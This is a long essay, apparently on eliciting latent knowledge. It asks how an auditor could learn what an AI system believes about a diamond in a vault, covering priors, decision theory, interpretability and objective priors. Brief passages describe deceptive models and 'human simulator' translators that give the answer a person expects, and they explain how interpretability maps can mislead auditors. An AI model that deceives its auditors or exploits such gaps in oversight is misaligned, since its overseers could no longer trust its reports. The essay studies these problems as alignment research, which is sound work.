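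This method keeps only the part of the prior that data can correct. As data accumulates, the choice of prior over cells matters less, and under some regularity conditions the range of estimates converges to the range that would remain for a perfectly informed observer of X. A related method in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) places a prior only on what the data can identify and aims to learn the identified set itself. For policy decisions, *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) recommends the full set of weights because a rule based on a single prior still depends on the part that data can't correct, even when the data is unlimited.

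In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) studies decision-making with sets of priors. A cautious owner might judge each option by its expected loss under the least favourable prior in the set. The owner can either choose a plan in advance that covers every possible picture, or wait for the picture and then choose. These two procedures lead to the same acts when there is a single prior, but can conflict when there is a set.

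For example, suppose the screen always shows a diamond, and the picture is sharp half the time and grainy half the time. The owner is sure that the diamond is gone in exactly 5% of cases, but has no idea how the thefts divide between sharp and grainy pictures. Thefts could make up as much as 10% of either kind if there were none among the other. Calling the police means a loss of 7 whether or not there was a theft, and an unreported theft means a loss of 100. Before seeing the picture, the worst expected loss from never calling is 5, so the owner plans not to call. After a sharp picture, the worst expected loss from not calling is 10, so the owner calls, and the same happens after a grainy picture. The owner therefore always calls, as if thefts made up 10% of both kinds of picture, which no prior in the original set allows.

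In Lim's own example, a policymaker must choose between always approving a policy and always rejecting it. The policymaker believes that the policy's average effect is zero and approves it if there is a tie. The policymaker therefore approves the policy when judging in advance, but rejects it when averaging the worst cases that follow each possible result. Lim proves that waiting for the data preserves the original set of priors exactly when every prior in the set gives the cells the same probabilities and the weights chosen in one cell don't restrict the weights in another. Giacomini and Kitagawa's set satisfies both conditions, but the owner's 5% breaks the second because it ties the two kinds of picture together. Lim concludes that people should reason from the worst case after seeing the data only if their set of priors has this form. An owner who really knows the overall theft rate would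 do better to make the plan in advance.

### When the range is too wide to use

Once the owner is certain that the screen shows a diamond, allowing every set of weights gives a range from 0 to 1. That range accurately reflects what the screen can show, but it does not help anyone decide whether to call the police. The same problem arose when Giacomini and Kitagawa applied their method to the effects of monetary policy. Every 90% region they reported contained zero, so at that level the analysis did not establish even the direction of any effect.

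Their reply is that the width is itself informative, because a narrower answer must have got its extra precision from somewhere. They measure how much came from the choice of weights by comparing the width of the usual Bayesian interval with the width of the robust one:

contribution of the weights = 1 − (width with one prior / width with every set of weights)

In the ages example, with unlimited data, an even prior over the year gives a contribution of 10%. For someone who is 90% sure that the true average lies between 40.45 and 40.55, the contribution is 90%. In the monetary study, assumptions about the signs of effects did little to narrow the range, so the standard results came largely from the unrevisable prior. By contrast, *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) reports that for oil supply shocks, the robust intervals were close to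 the ordinary ones, so the choice of weights made little difference.

A second reply is to allow some weights and exclude others. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that a single prior and a completely open set can both misrepresent what a researcher knows, and they propose sets in between. A common construction, called contamination, keeps most of a benchmark prior and leaves a small share open. If the owner leaves 5% of the weight in the diamond cell open, the probability that the diamond is there lies between 0.940 and 0.990. Lim shows that sets built this way inside each cell satisfy both conditions for waiting until the data arrives.

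Limiting the weights also lets the owner learn from imperfect instruments. The sound scale multiplies every prior's odds by 49.5, but odds that were unrestricted before the reading remain unrestricted after it. With 5% contamination, a reading of "present" narrows the owner's range to between 0.9987 and 0.9998. Giacomini and Kitagawa's method avoids the difficulty differently, by defining the cells according to what the data can distinguish. Installing a scale known to be sound therefore creates finer cells, and the owner has to choose a single prior over them.

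However, somebody still has to choose the benchmark and the 5%, and no data about the screen can correct either choice. If the system's weights are the benchmark, the same contamination gives a range from 0.475 to 0.525, which does not overlap the owner's range. To include both views, the owner would have to leave about half the weight open.

Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, defend using an informative prior openly when evidence supports it, such as historical data or earlier surveys. For the vault, an insurer might have inspected hundreds of similar vaults and recorded how often the screen was wrong. Those inspections split the cells in other buildings, and they give a good reason to prefer one set of weights for the owner's vault if it resembles the ones inspected.

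## What behaviour and internal structure leave open about a system's beliefs

An insurer's records can improve an owner's estimate of where the diamond is, but they don't show what the system believes. Evidence of that has to come from the system's behaviour or its internal activity. But more than one prior is consistent with the same choices, and the internal activity doesn't determine which of the system's states stand for which human concepts.

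### What choices reveal

An owner who doesn't install an alarm may think theft unlikely, or may not care much about losing the diamond. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out how much beliefs and desires can vary without changing an agent's preferences. Jeffrey's decision theory gives every proposition A a probability, P(A), and a desirability, V(A). The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. An agent prefers whichever proposition is more desirable.

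Given one such pair, the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation produces another:

P′(A) = P(A) × (c × V(A) + d)

V′(A) = (a × V(A) + b) / (c × V(A) + d)

The constants must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be greater than 0, so that the order of preference stays the same. Second, c × V(A) + d must be greater than 0 for every A with positive probability, so that the new probabilities stay positive. Third, c × V(T) + d must equal 1, where T is the proposition true in every world, so that the new probabilities sum to one.

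Let A be "the diamond is in the vault", and take a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| not A | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both pairs rank A above T and T above "not A". They also give the same ranking for any number of propositions, because V′ rises whenever V does. V′ is still a proper weighted average, because P′ × V′ equals P × (aV + b), which is additive across mutually exclusive propositions.

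Suppose the system is certain that the screen shows a diamond and unsure only whether the diamond is there. Its probability for H is then 0.5 on one description and 0.75 on the other, and its preferences fit both equally well. Other constants can move the probability further. With these starting numbers, b = 0, d = 1, and c can be anything between −1 and 1, so P′(A) = 0.5 × (1 + c) can be anything between 0 and 1. *Policy Alignment*, an essay on whose beliefs an assistant should act on, gives a more human example. An agent that wants as much love as possible appears to ignore evidence that love isn't real. It may think that possibility very improbable, or it may not care what happens if love isn't real.

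The transformation has less effect where the agent is indifferent. It multiplies the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed. A system that cares only about the diamond therefore has a definite ratio between the probabilities of an intact camera and a bypassed one, provided the diamond is there in both cases. The owner wants the ratio between the probabilities of the diamond being there and being gone, which remains open.

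### Extra assumptions that pick one prior

If there is no limit to how good or how bad things can get for an agent, c must be zero, because any other value would make some probability negative. Then d = 1 and P′ = P, so the agent has a single prior. But there is no obvious reason to assume that desirability is unlimited in both directions for a system trained on rewards between 0 and 1.

Another approach is to offer bets. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a standard test for people, in which they choose between a dollar if one thing is true and a dollar if another is. In the example above, an agent described by P and V might gain 0.1 in desirability from an unexpected dollar, whether or not the diamond is there. It would be indifferent between betting that the diamond is there and betting that it is gone. On the second description, the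 same dollar is worth about 0.04 if the diamond is there and 0.36 if it is gone.

The second description must still make the agent indifferent between the bets, which it does by treating the choice of bet as slight evidence about the diamond. The probability that the diamond is there becomes 0.756 after a bet on its presence and 0.732 after a bet on its absence. An experimenter can rule out this description by assuming that a dollar is worth the same whether or not the diamond is there and that betting has no bearing on where the diamond is. These assumptions are reasonable for small bets between strangers, but they are less reasonable for an owner who would need the dollar more after a burglary, and the owner's choices cannot confirm them.

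Bets and payments for accurate forecasts don't work well on language models, which can't receive the money. Herrmann and Levinstein also doubt that such models have clear preferences, and in 2024 they described the models' behaviour as quite limited. Models that work as agents now provide much more behaviour to study. But the transformation preserves every preference, so a longer record of choices doesn't remove the ambiguity unless we add an assumption like the ones above.

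### Whether a language model has one prior

An auditor could instead ask a model for its probabilities, but the answers reveal a prior only if some prior fits them all. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that the diamond is in the vault and, when asked separately, 0.5 that it is not. These sum to 1.2, so no probability distribution fits both. The answers can be made consistent by dividing each by 1.2, which changes the first to 0.583, or by subtracting 0.1 from each, which changes it to 0.6. The result therefore depends on the method chosen by whoever corrects the answers.

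For translation, the most important test compares a model's answers before and after it sees evidence. Suppose its first answers match the owner's prior in the four-world vault. After seeing a diamond on the screen, it should give the same probability as the owner, 0.989, that the real diamond is there. If it says 0.8 and has learned nothing else, its first answers do not reflect the prior it is reasoning from. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model must update this way before people can usefully credit it with beliefs. They think it may be reasonable to expect some consistency within one conversation, but not across training, which keeps changing the model's internal settings.

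They propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, all of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic or the laws of probability, and gives the same answer when a sentence is reworded |
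| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when producing its output |

No single standard is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a method that other researchers had trained for accuracy on simple factual sentences without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. This counts against the method at least as much as against the model, because the method may have picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. The result still shows that a decoded number can fail as a probability even when most of the answers look right.

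Coherence, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. For any possible world w, the property "true in w" obeys every law of logic, so a decoder that found this property would be perfectly coherent even if the model gave w no credence. Requiring accuracy as well rules out worlds that differ from ours on the test questions, but researchers can only test questions whose answers they know. On those questions, a decoder for "true" may give the same answers as one for "true and easy to check online".

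The fourth standard requires a different kind of evidence, which comes from intervening on the model's representations. If a researcher changes how a model represents the sentence "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain. Such interventions can show that a representation affects the output. They are harder to interpret for belief than for grammar, because a helpful model and a deceptive one would use the same belief in different ways.

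### Meaning when every sentence stays true

Even if a system has one coherent prior, that prior is over the system's own variables, so an auditor still has to work out which of those variables concerns the diamond. Philosophers have long debated a similar problem about theories and words.

The philosopher W. V. Quine discussed theories that imply exactly the same observations. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, and neither word appears in any report of an observation, the new book makes the same predictions as the old one but contradicts it about electrons. Quine regarded the two books as one theory in different words, since swapping the words again restores the original. But our theory of the world goes beyond all possible observations, so Quine believed it must have rivals that fit every possible observation and that we would see no way to reword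 into ours.

For example, if an AI system believed that someone calling coin tosses was telling the truth, and a person believed the caller was lying, they could agree on every forecast while disagreeing about the coin.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* introduces Hilary Putnam's model-theoretic argument about reference with three sprinters, Usain Bolt, Justin Gatlin and Asafa Powell. Suppose a theory consists of the sentences "b is Jamaican", "g is not Jamaican" and "p is Jamaican". All three are true if the letters name Bolt, Gatlin and Powell in that order. They are also true if b names Gatlin, g names Powell and p names Bolt, as long as "Jamaican" now applies to Gatlin and Bolt but not to Powell. The same method works for any theory, because we can match any reshuffling of the objects by reshuffling what the words apply to. So even if every sentence in a theory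 is true, that doesn't determine what its words refer to.

According to Sher's *The model-theoretic argument*, Putnam concluded that we cannot theoretically determine what our words refer to, and that we must give up the idea of truth as correspondence with reality. An obvious objection is that "Bolt" refers to Bolt because people used the name in his presence and passed it on. Putnam answered that this explanation only adds sentences to the theory, and that their words, including "refers" and "because", can also be reinterpreted.

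David Lewis replied that the naturalness of properties can constrain reference without the need for another sentence. A property is more natural when the things that share it really are alike, and a correct interpretation assigns words the more natural properties where it can. On this view, "Jamaican" does not mean "either Gatlin or Bolt", even if no one has said so, because that property is less natural.

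The argument also applies to AI. Suppose developers train a translator to answer questions about the vault by looking up the system's internal states in a dictionary, and reward it for agreeing with people. One dictionary links the word "diamond" to the system's representation of diamonds, and another links it to the representation of something else that happens to follow the same pattern in the training examples. Both agree with every answer people give. A human interpreter can ask a foreign speaker whether a translation sounds right, but this translator gets no such correction from the system. And if people sometimes answer wrongly, a dictionary that produces the same wrong answers scores higher than the intended one.

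A human simulator, which gives the answer a person would give, could also construct a dictionary under which the system's states make that answer true. Such constructions are possible in principle because any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. The simulator would never contradict its dictionary, so it would be honest in a narrow sense, but its answers would contain only the person's opinion.

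A small case shows how much people's answers leave open. Suppose the system's state consists of three on-off features, giving eight possible states, and the second feature is on when someone has tampered with the camera and off otherwise. If the training examples include no tampering, people label only the four states in which the second feature is off. Each of the other four could mean that the diamond is there or that it is gone, so 16 dictionaries fit every label. Eight of these dictionaries map any given tampering state to "the diamond is there" and eight map it to "the diamond is gone". Giving the dictionaries equal weight therefore yields a probability of one half that the diamond is there in that state, whatever the labels were. Any other probability requires a preference among dictionaries, which is in effect a prior over them.

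### How many explanations fit one network

Besides comparing a neural network's states with sentences, researchers in mechanistic interpretability can change one of its internal values and observe the effect. They use such experiments to work out which computations the network performs and where. The experiments rule out many dictionaries for translating the network's states into sentences, but several studies have found that a large number can still fit the results.

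Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. This function can be built from simpler operations such as "and" and "or" in several ways, and the researchers wanted to find the one the network uses. They first tested whether each subnetwork could compute "exclusive or" alone, and found 85 that made no errors. Together, these had 45,543 consistent readings of what their neurons compute, an average of 535.8 per subnetwork.

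They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithms' steps should. They found 159 ways of placing the algorithms in the network that passed this test perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm. Going from two neurons per hidden layer to five raised the median count from 38 to 910,000 in the first search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four operations.

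The problem also occurs in language models, though toy networks may exaggerate it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of the neurons that a typical demonstration would single out, in three families of trained models answering questions in ordinary language. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This complicates translation, because people most need help understanding a system's beliefs when it is uncertain.

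Some of this multiplicity is harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes work by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, so an auditor could learn what the model was computing from any of them. Some of it may also be noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates explanations that vary because researchers had limited data from explanations that no amount of data could tell apart. More careful experiments can deal with the first kind, but exhaustive searches by Méloux and colleagues show that the second kind also exists.

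### When the map can be anything

The searches for algorithms rely on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm describes a complicated network. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Because networks usually spread information over many neurons, the researcher applies an alignment map before copying. The map rewrites the activations in new coordinates so that each step of the algorithm corresponds to its own set of coordinates.

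Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The first assumption holds for text, and the authors argue that the others are reasonable for many modern networks.

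Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that could not perform the task they were given. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm under test tracks the order in which the names appear. They trained flexible non-linear maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps matched the algorithm perfectly even in untrained models with random parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could also be fitted to them.

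If an auditor can use a map to find an orderly algorithm in a random network, using one to find a belief about the diamond in a trained network proves little. Simple maps gave more informative results. Linear maps, which here only rotate or reflect the coordinates, matched almost perfectly only once the 410-million-parameter model had finished training, and their success roughly tracked the model's own performance. In a separate test, a non-linear map broke down on names that had not been used to fit it, which suggests that it relied on particular names rather than a general rule in the model.

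Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. They hold that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, and that an explanation is good if it helps people predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can say whether both pairs show the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". If the child has a general rule, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. A map that fits only the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

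This provides an external check on the choice of map. Geiger and colleagues see this check as a partial defence of linear maps, because later parts of the network may easily use information in a linear form. But they expect the right restrictions to differ between kinds of system and task. The choice then depends partly on which new cases people want to predict, and a map that works for new names might still fail for cameras that someone has tampered with.

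Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for features that a map creates by joining two unrelated directions in a model's activations, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that pushes the output one way or the other. They invented a rule, absent from English, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. With a linear map in a Pythia model, they could still switch the verb by swapping in the activations of a sentence with a subject of the other gender, because the map had tied the model's information about gender to its control over verbs.

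Their second example could fool a careful researcher, because the feature was plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers found two dimensions that seemed to hold this carried digit, since changing them could turn the answer from 91 into 81. But when they deleted both dimensions, the model's addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so the test isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the model adds without relying on those dimensions.

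The same could happen with a system that reports on a diamond in a vault. The system might represent whether the camera is intact, and separately have a direction that controls whether it answers "the diamond is safe". If an auditor's map combined the two into one feature, the auditor would credit the system with a belief about what tampering means for the diamond, even though the system never connected them. Deleting the supposed feature, as well as changing it, would help expose the mistake.

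### Whether a better rule removes the choice

Many maps fit, and preferring the simplest did not single out one explanation in the networks Méloux and colleagues studied. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which an input X, either 0 or 1, is copied to two internal nodes, A and B, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are equally small, and any rule that treats the nodes alike has to rate them equally.

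Intervening on the nodes resolves the tie. Setting A to 0 while X is 1 leaves the output at 1, because B is still on. The circuit containing only A predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 0 instead rules out the circuit containing only B in the same way. Only the larger circuit with both nodes fits the results, whereas the preference for simplicity had favoured the two smaller ones.

Simplicity also depends on which features count as basic. In the example with three on-off features, one dictionary says the diamond is there if the first feature is on, and another says it is there if the first two features differ. They agree whenever the second feature is off, so they fit the same labels, but they disagree in every case of tampering. The first dictionary looks simpler because it uses only one feature. But suppose we replace the first feature with a new one that is on when the original first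 and second features differ. The same system is now described differently, and the second dictionary needs only one feature while the first needs two. Someone who prefers short dictionaries therefore has to decide which description of the system to use when measuring their length.

In reply to Putnam, Lewis suggests using the more natural description. For a physical theory, that might mean properties that feature in the laws of nature. For a network, Geiger and colleagues suggest favouring representations native to how the system works, which researchers can look for by studying what it reads, uses and learns. This is better than choosing by taste, because experiments can help test the choice. But what is natural for the system may not be natural for a person, and the system's most natural variable could leave the diamond's location open. *ELK Thought Dump* raises a related worry that an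 imagined interpreter who knows all the physical facts has direct access to reality's own categories, which no actual auditor has. In their work on natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell try to avoid relying on a ranking of naturalness by proving when two agents' variables must correspond.

De Blanc's 2011 paper on ontological crises offers a more mechanical rule. When an agent replaces its model of the world, it looks for probabilistic maps from the old model to the new one and back that make the two models' behaviour differ as little as possible. It then uses these maps to translate its goals into the new model. The same method could translate beliefs from a system's model into a person's.

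Suppose a system's model of a vault is coarser than the owner's. The owner's model has two states in which the screen shows a diamond, one where the diamond is there and one where a thief has taken it and left a recording. Each hour, a diamond in the vault has a 1% chance of being stolen this way, and a stolen diamond never returns. The system's model has a single state, "a diamond on the screen", which lasts. Both of the owner's states map onto this one, so mapping back requires a probability p that the diamond is there.

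De Blanc's method chooses p so that translating into the system's model and back changes the owner's predictions as little as possible. The owner's own model gives a 0.99 probability that the diamond will be there after an hour if it was there at the start, and 0 if it was gone. Translating either starting state into the system's model, letting an hour pass and translating back gives a probability of p. If relative entropy measures the mismatch and both starting states count equally, the best p is the average of the owner's two predictions, or 0.495. If the starting states count in proportion to the owner's original weights, 91 to 1, the best p is 0.979.

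Relative entropy also depends on which distribution comes first. Reversing the order makes the best p exactly 0, because any positive probability that the diamond is there then counts as infinitely far from the owner's certainty that a stolen diamond never comes back. With the original order, the same two models give 0.979, close to the owner's answer, if the designer weights the starting states by the owner's prior, and 0.495, close to even odds, if the designer weights them equally. The rule therefore still needs within-cell weights, which the designer supplies by deciding how much each starting state counts.

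## Whether there is an objectively correct prior

De Blanc's rule for translating between models still left the designer to choose within-cell weights. If the evidence fixed a single rational prior, the designer would have nothing to choose, and the question of whose prior to use would have a neutral answer. The cryptographer Wei Dai has argued that the answer depends on what probabilities are. Objective Bayesians have proposed several rules for finding a single rational prior, and the vault is small enough to test them.

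### Equal weights

According to van Fraassen's *Indifference* (1989), Leibniz had stated the principle of indifference by 1678. In the four-world vault, the principle gives each world a probability of 1/4. Three worlds are consistent with a diamond on the screen, and the diamond is present in two of them, so the translation is 2/3.

Suppose the owner learns nothing new but notices that a thief could hide a theft in three ways: by replaying a recording, by propping a photograph in front of the lens, or by editing the video signal. The world "diamond absent, camera tampered with" becomes three worlds. The screen now shows a diamond in five worlds, and the translation falls to 2/5. If the owner splits "diamond present, camera tampered with" in the same way, the translation rises to 4/7. Under equal weights, the translation is the share of listed worlds in the cell that contain the diamond, so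 a suitable list can produce any fraction between zero and one.

Using the most detailed list would not help, because there is always more detail to add. A photograph can be large or small, and a recording can come from any day of the year. For continuous quantities, there is no finest list. In van Fraassen's best-known example, a factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less?

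| Quantity spread evenly | Possible values | Values that count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | up to 2 cm | up to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | up to 4 cm² | up to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | up to 8 cm³ | up to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

The question is the same in every row, since a cube with an edge of 1 cm has a face of 1 cm² and a volume of 1 cm³. Knowing more about the factory might show which row to use, but the principle was meant for cases where we lack such knowledge. Schwarz says in *Simplicity and indifference* that the hard part is explaining which similarities between possibilities justify giving them equal probability.

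Even when people agree on a list of possibilities, weighting them equally can cause problems. Gallow (2022), in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, argues that equal weights conflict with respecting objective chances if what happens can differ from what the chances would suggest. Suppose a lock's chance of failing tonight is either 10% or 90%. Combining each chance with each outcome gives four possibilities. If all four have equal weight, the probability that the lock fails, given that its chance of failing is 10%, is one half, but someone who knew that chance should assign failure a probability of 10%.

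### Maximum entropy

In *Prior Probabilities*, the physicist Jaynes (1968) started from the requirement that two people with the same relevant information should assign the same prior. He thought applied statistics should use the facts behind personal opinions rather than the opinions themselves. For example, an engineer's opinion about a machine's reliability deserves attention because it rests on calculations of stress and wear, so the analysis should use those calculations.

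To turn information into a prior, Jaynes recommended choosing, among all the distributions that agree with the information, the one with the greatest entropy:

entropy = −Σw π(w) × log π(w)

Entropy is greatest when every world on the list has the same probability. Maximum entropy therefore gives the same answer as indifference when people know nothing, and departs from equal weights only as far as their information requires.

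Suppose police records show that thieves have tampered with 2% of cameras like the owner's. Maximum entropy divides the 2% equally between the two worlds with tampering and the other 98% equally between the two without. When the screen shows a diamond, the translation is

(0.49 + 0.01) / (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.50 / 0.51 ≈ 0.980

Splitting "absent and tampered" into three methods now lowers the answer only to 0.971, whereas without the records it lowered the answer from 0.67 to 0.40. A single relevant fact has made the choice of list much less important.

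A fact about the screen has no such effect. If the records show only that screens like this one display a diamond 90% of the time, maximum entropy divides the 90% equally among the worlds in the diamond cell. The answers are again 2/3 with one list and 2/5 with the other. Data about a coarse variable, such as what the screen displays, can't correct the weights within a cell, and under maximum entropy those weights depend here on the list.

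For continuous quantities, Jaynes recognised that the ordinary formula gives different results for edge length and volume. He replaced it with one that compares the prior, p, with a background measure, m:

entropy = −∫ p(x) × log[p(x) / m(x)] dx

The result no longer depends on the description, as long as m changes with it. But if people know only the range of possible values, the rule returns m, rescaled to sum to one. So m is the prior for complete ignorance, and it has to come from somewhere other than the rule. The same thing can happen with a list of worlds. If the owner gives "absent and tampered" a background weight of three and every other world a weight of one, maximum entropy produces 2/5 without any splitting.

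Jaynes also argued that maximum entropy is most useful when it fails, because a wrong prediction shows that some information is missing. By 1900, physicists knew that calculations of this kind, developed by Josiah Willard Gibbs, gave the wrong heat capacities for real materials. The missing information was that energy comes in discrete levels, which became part of quantum theory. But this defence works only if somebody can see a prediction fail. An owner with the wrong within-cell weights can predict every picture on the screen correctly and so never see any sign that the weights are wrong.

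### Symmetry

Jaynes proposed finding the background measure by asking which changes would leave a problem the same. For example, two people whose watches run at different speeds might both estimate how often thieves attack vaults. If neither knows anything about the time scale, they face the same problem and should use the same form of prior. Only a prior proportional to 1 divided by the attack rate meets this condition. It makes a rate between 1 and 10 attacks a year as probable as one between 10 and 100.

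This also works for the cube factory if we exclude sizes near zero. Given that an edge is between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that it is at most 2 cm is log 2 / log 3, or 0.631. Given that a face is between 1 and 9 cm², the probability that it is at most 4 cm² is log 4 / log 9, which is also 0.631.

Symmetry arguments have also had experimental success. In the eighteenth century, Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor would cross one of a set of parallel lines. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, spreading probability evenly over the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line gives about 31.8%, and experiments agree closely. Spreading it evenly over how far the needle extends perpendicular to the lines, instead of over its angle, gives 25%. Van Fraassen points out that we can reject this alternative without an experiment, because it would make the answer depend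 on which way the lines run.

However, symmetry doesn't always determine a single answer. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, and we want the probability that at least half of it is water. Applying the rule that worked for the cubes to water's share of the total gives 0.267, while applying it to the ratio of wine to water gives 0.5. Both quantities are positive and neither depends on the unit of measurement, so the rule seems equally suitable for both. According to van Fraassen, Jaynes accepted that this ambiguity remains. Van Fraassen concludes that these methods work when nature has the symmetries we assumed, and that we cannot know in advance whether it does.

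The vault problem has few useful symmetries. No change of units turns a real diamond into a recording of one while leaving the problem the same. Jaynes notes that when a problem has fewer symmetries than unknowns, the symmetries only partly determine the prior. So symmetry might give the owner a prior for the rate of attacks, but not for how often a successful thief leaves a recording.

Even for a single unknown proportion, people have proposed different priors to represent ignorance. Suppose an insurer inspects 100 vaults whose screens show a diamond and finds that one picture is misleading. Laplace's uniform prior gives a probability of 2/102, or about 2%, that the next such picture is misleading, while the prior Jaynes derived from symmetry gives 1%. If the insurer finds 100 misleading pictures in 10,000 inspections, both priors give about 1%. Inspection distinguishes misleading pictures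 from accurate ones, so enough inspections make the choice between these priors unimportant. Jaynes also argued that Laplace's prior suits someone who already knows that both outcomes are possible, which is a reason for choosing it in that case.

He never considered the wider problem solved. *Ignorance priors and transformation groups*, a chapter in his later textbook, calls the task of turning information into a unique prior the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

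### Simplicity

In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that favours simple explanations. It depends on a universal machine, U, which is an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can, once it has a suitable translator. Observations are written as a string of zeros and ones. The prior weight of a string b is

M(b) = Σp 2^(−length of p)

The sum covers every program p that makes U print a string beginning with b, except programs with unnecessary bits at the end. Each additional bit halves a program's contribution, so a 10-bit program adds 1/1,024. The result is roughly the chance that U would print b if we fed it coin tosses. The weights can sum to less than one because some programs stop printing, but they can be rescaled.

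The weights in this prior depend on the choice of programming language, which determines how long each program has to be, even though the prior looks neutral because it gives some weight to every pattern that a computer could generate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a string of ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. In a language with unusual basic instructions, the second program can be shorter, and the corresponding prior then makes a one more likely than a zero as the next digit.

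The standard reply relies on the invariance theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(b), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string b,

|K on U − K on V| ≤ c

The constant is roughly the length of the longer of the two translators between the machines, and it doesn't depend on b. The prior uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of c bits can change a string's weight by a factor of about 2 to the power c. This holds even when the difference is a tiny fraction of the string's complexity, such as 1,000 bits out of a billion.

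To apply this to the vault, someone has to encode its worlds as strings, which is a further choice. Suppose that on machine U, the world with a real diamond takes 20 bits to describe and the world with a thief's recording takes 30. Machine V has a short built-in instruction for recordings, so the figures are reversed. The description lengths on the two machines never differ by more than 10 bits. If we weight each world by its shortest description, U gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the diamond is there, and V gives odds of 1 to 1,024.

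These odds differ by a factor of about a million. Usually, 20 independent observations, each twice as probable in one world as in the other, would be enough to correct this. But both worlds produce the same picture on the screen, so more pictures would not change the odds. The additive constant therefore matters most where translation needs a prior.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, also warns that the constant can matter. For any two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as strings get longer, but for a fixed string, we can choose machines that make the difference in complexity as large as we like. Sterkenburg describes a theorem that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing weights for a mixture of prediction methods, so on this account, choosing a machine amounts to choosing a prior.

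### Whether simplicity priors converge

Solomonoff's defenders can reply that any two of his priors give positive probability to the same events, so by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins the priors' predictions almost surely merge. But these are predictions about future observations, which may not include the diamond. Also, no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, so people would have to use approximations, and Neth shows that these may never converge.

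The proof uses an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any prior that a computer can calculate, we can build a sequence by always choosing the next bit that the prior makes less probable, or either bit if they are equally probable. A program can generate this sequence, but the prior never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so it must give the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Two approximations can give zero probability to different sequences, so they may not meet the condition for merging, and more shared evidence could even increase their disagreement. Neth concludes that defenders can't appeal both to convergence to answer the worry about language and to approximations to answer the worry about computation.

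Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) give another reply in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. They argue that the choice of machine matters only for short strings, and that we can lengthen a string by putting our background knowledge in front of it, up to all of scientific knowledge. This would help the owner if that knowledge included records of how often recordings replace real diamonds, because such records split the cell. A physics library with nothing about burglary might leave the odds almost unchanged, however long it was.

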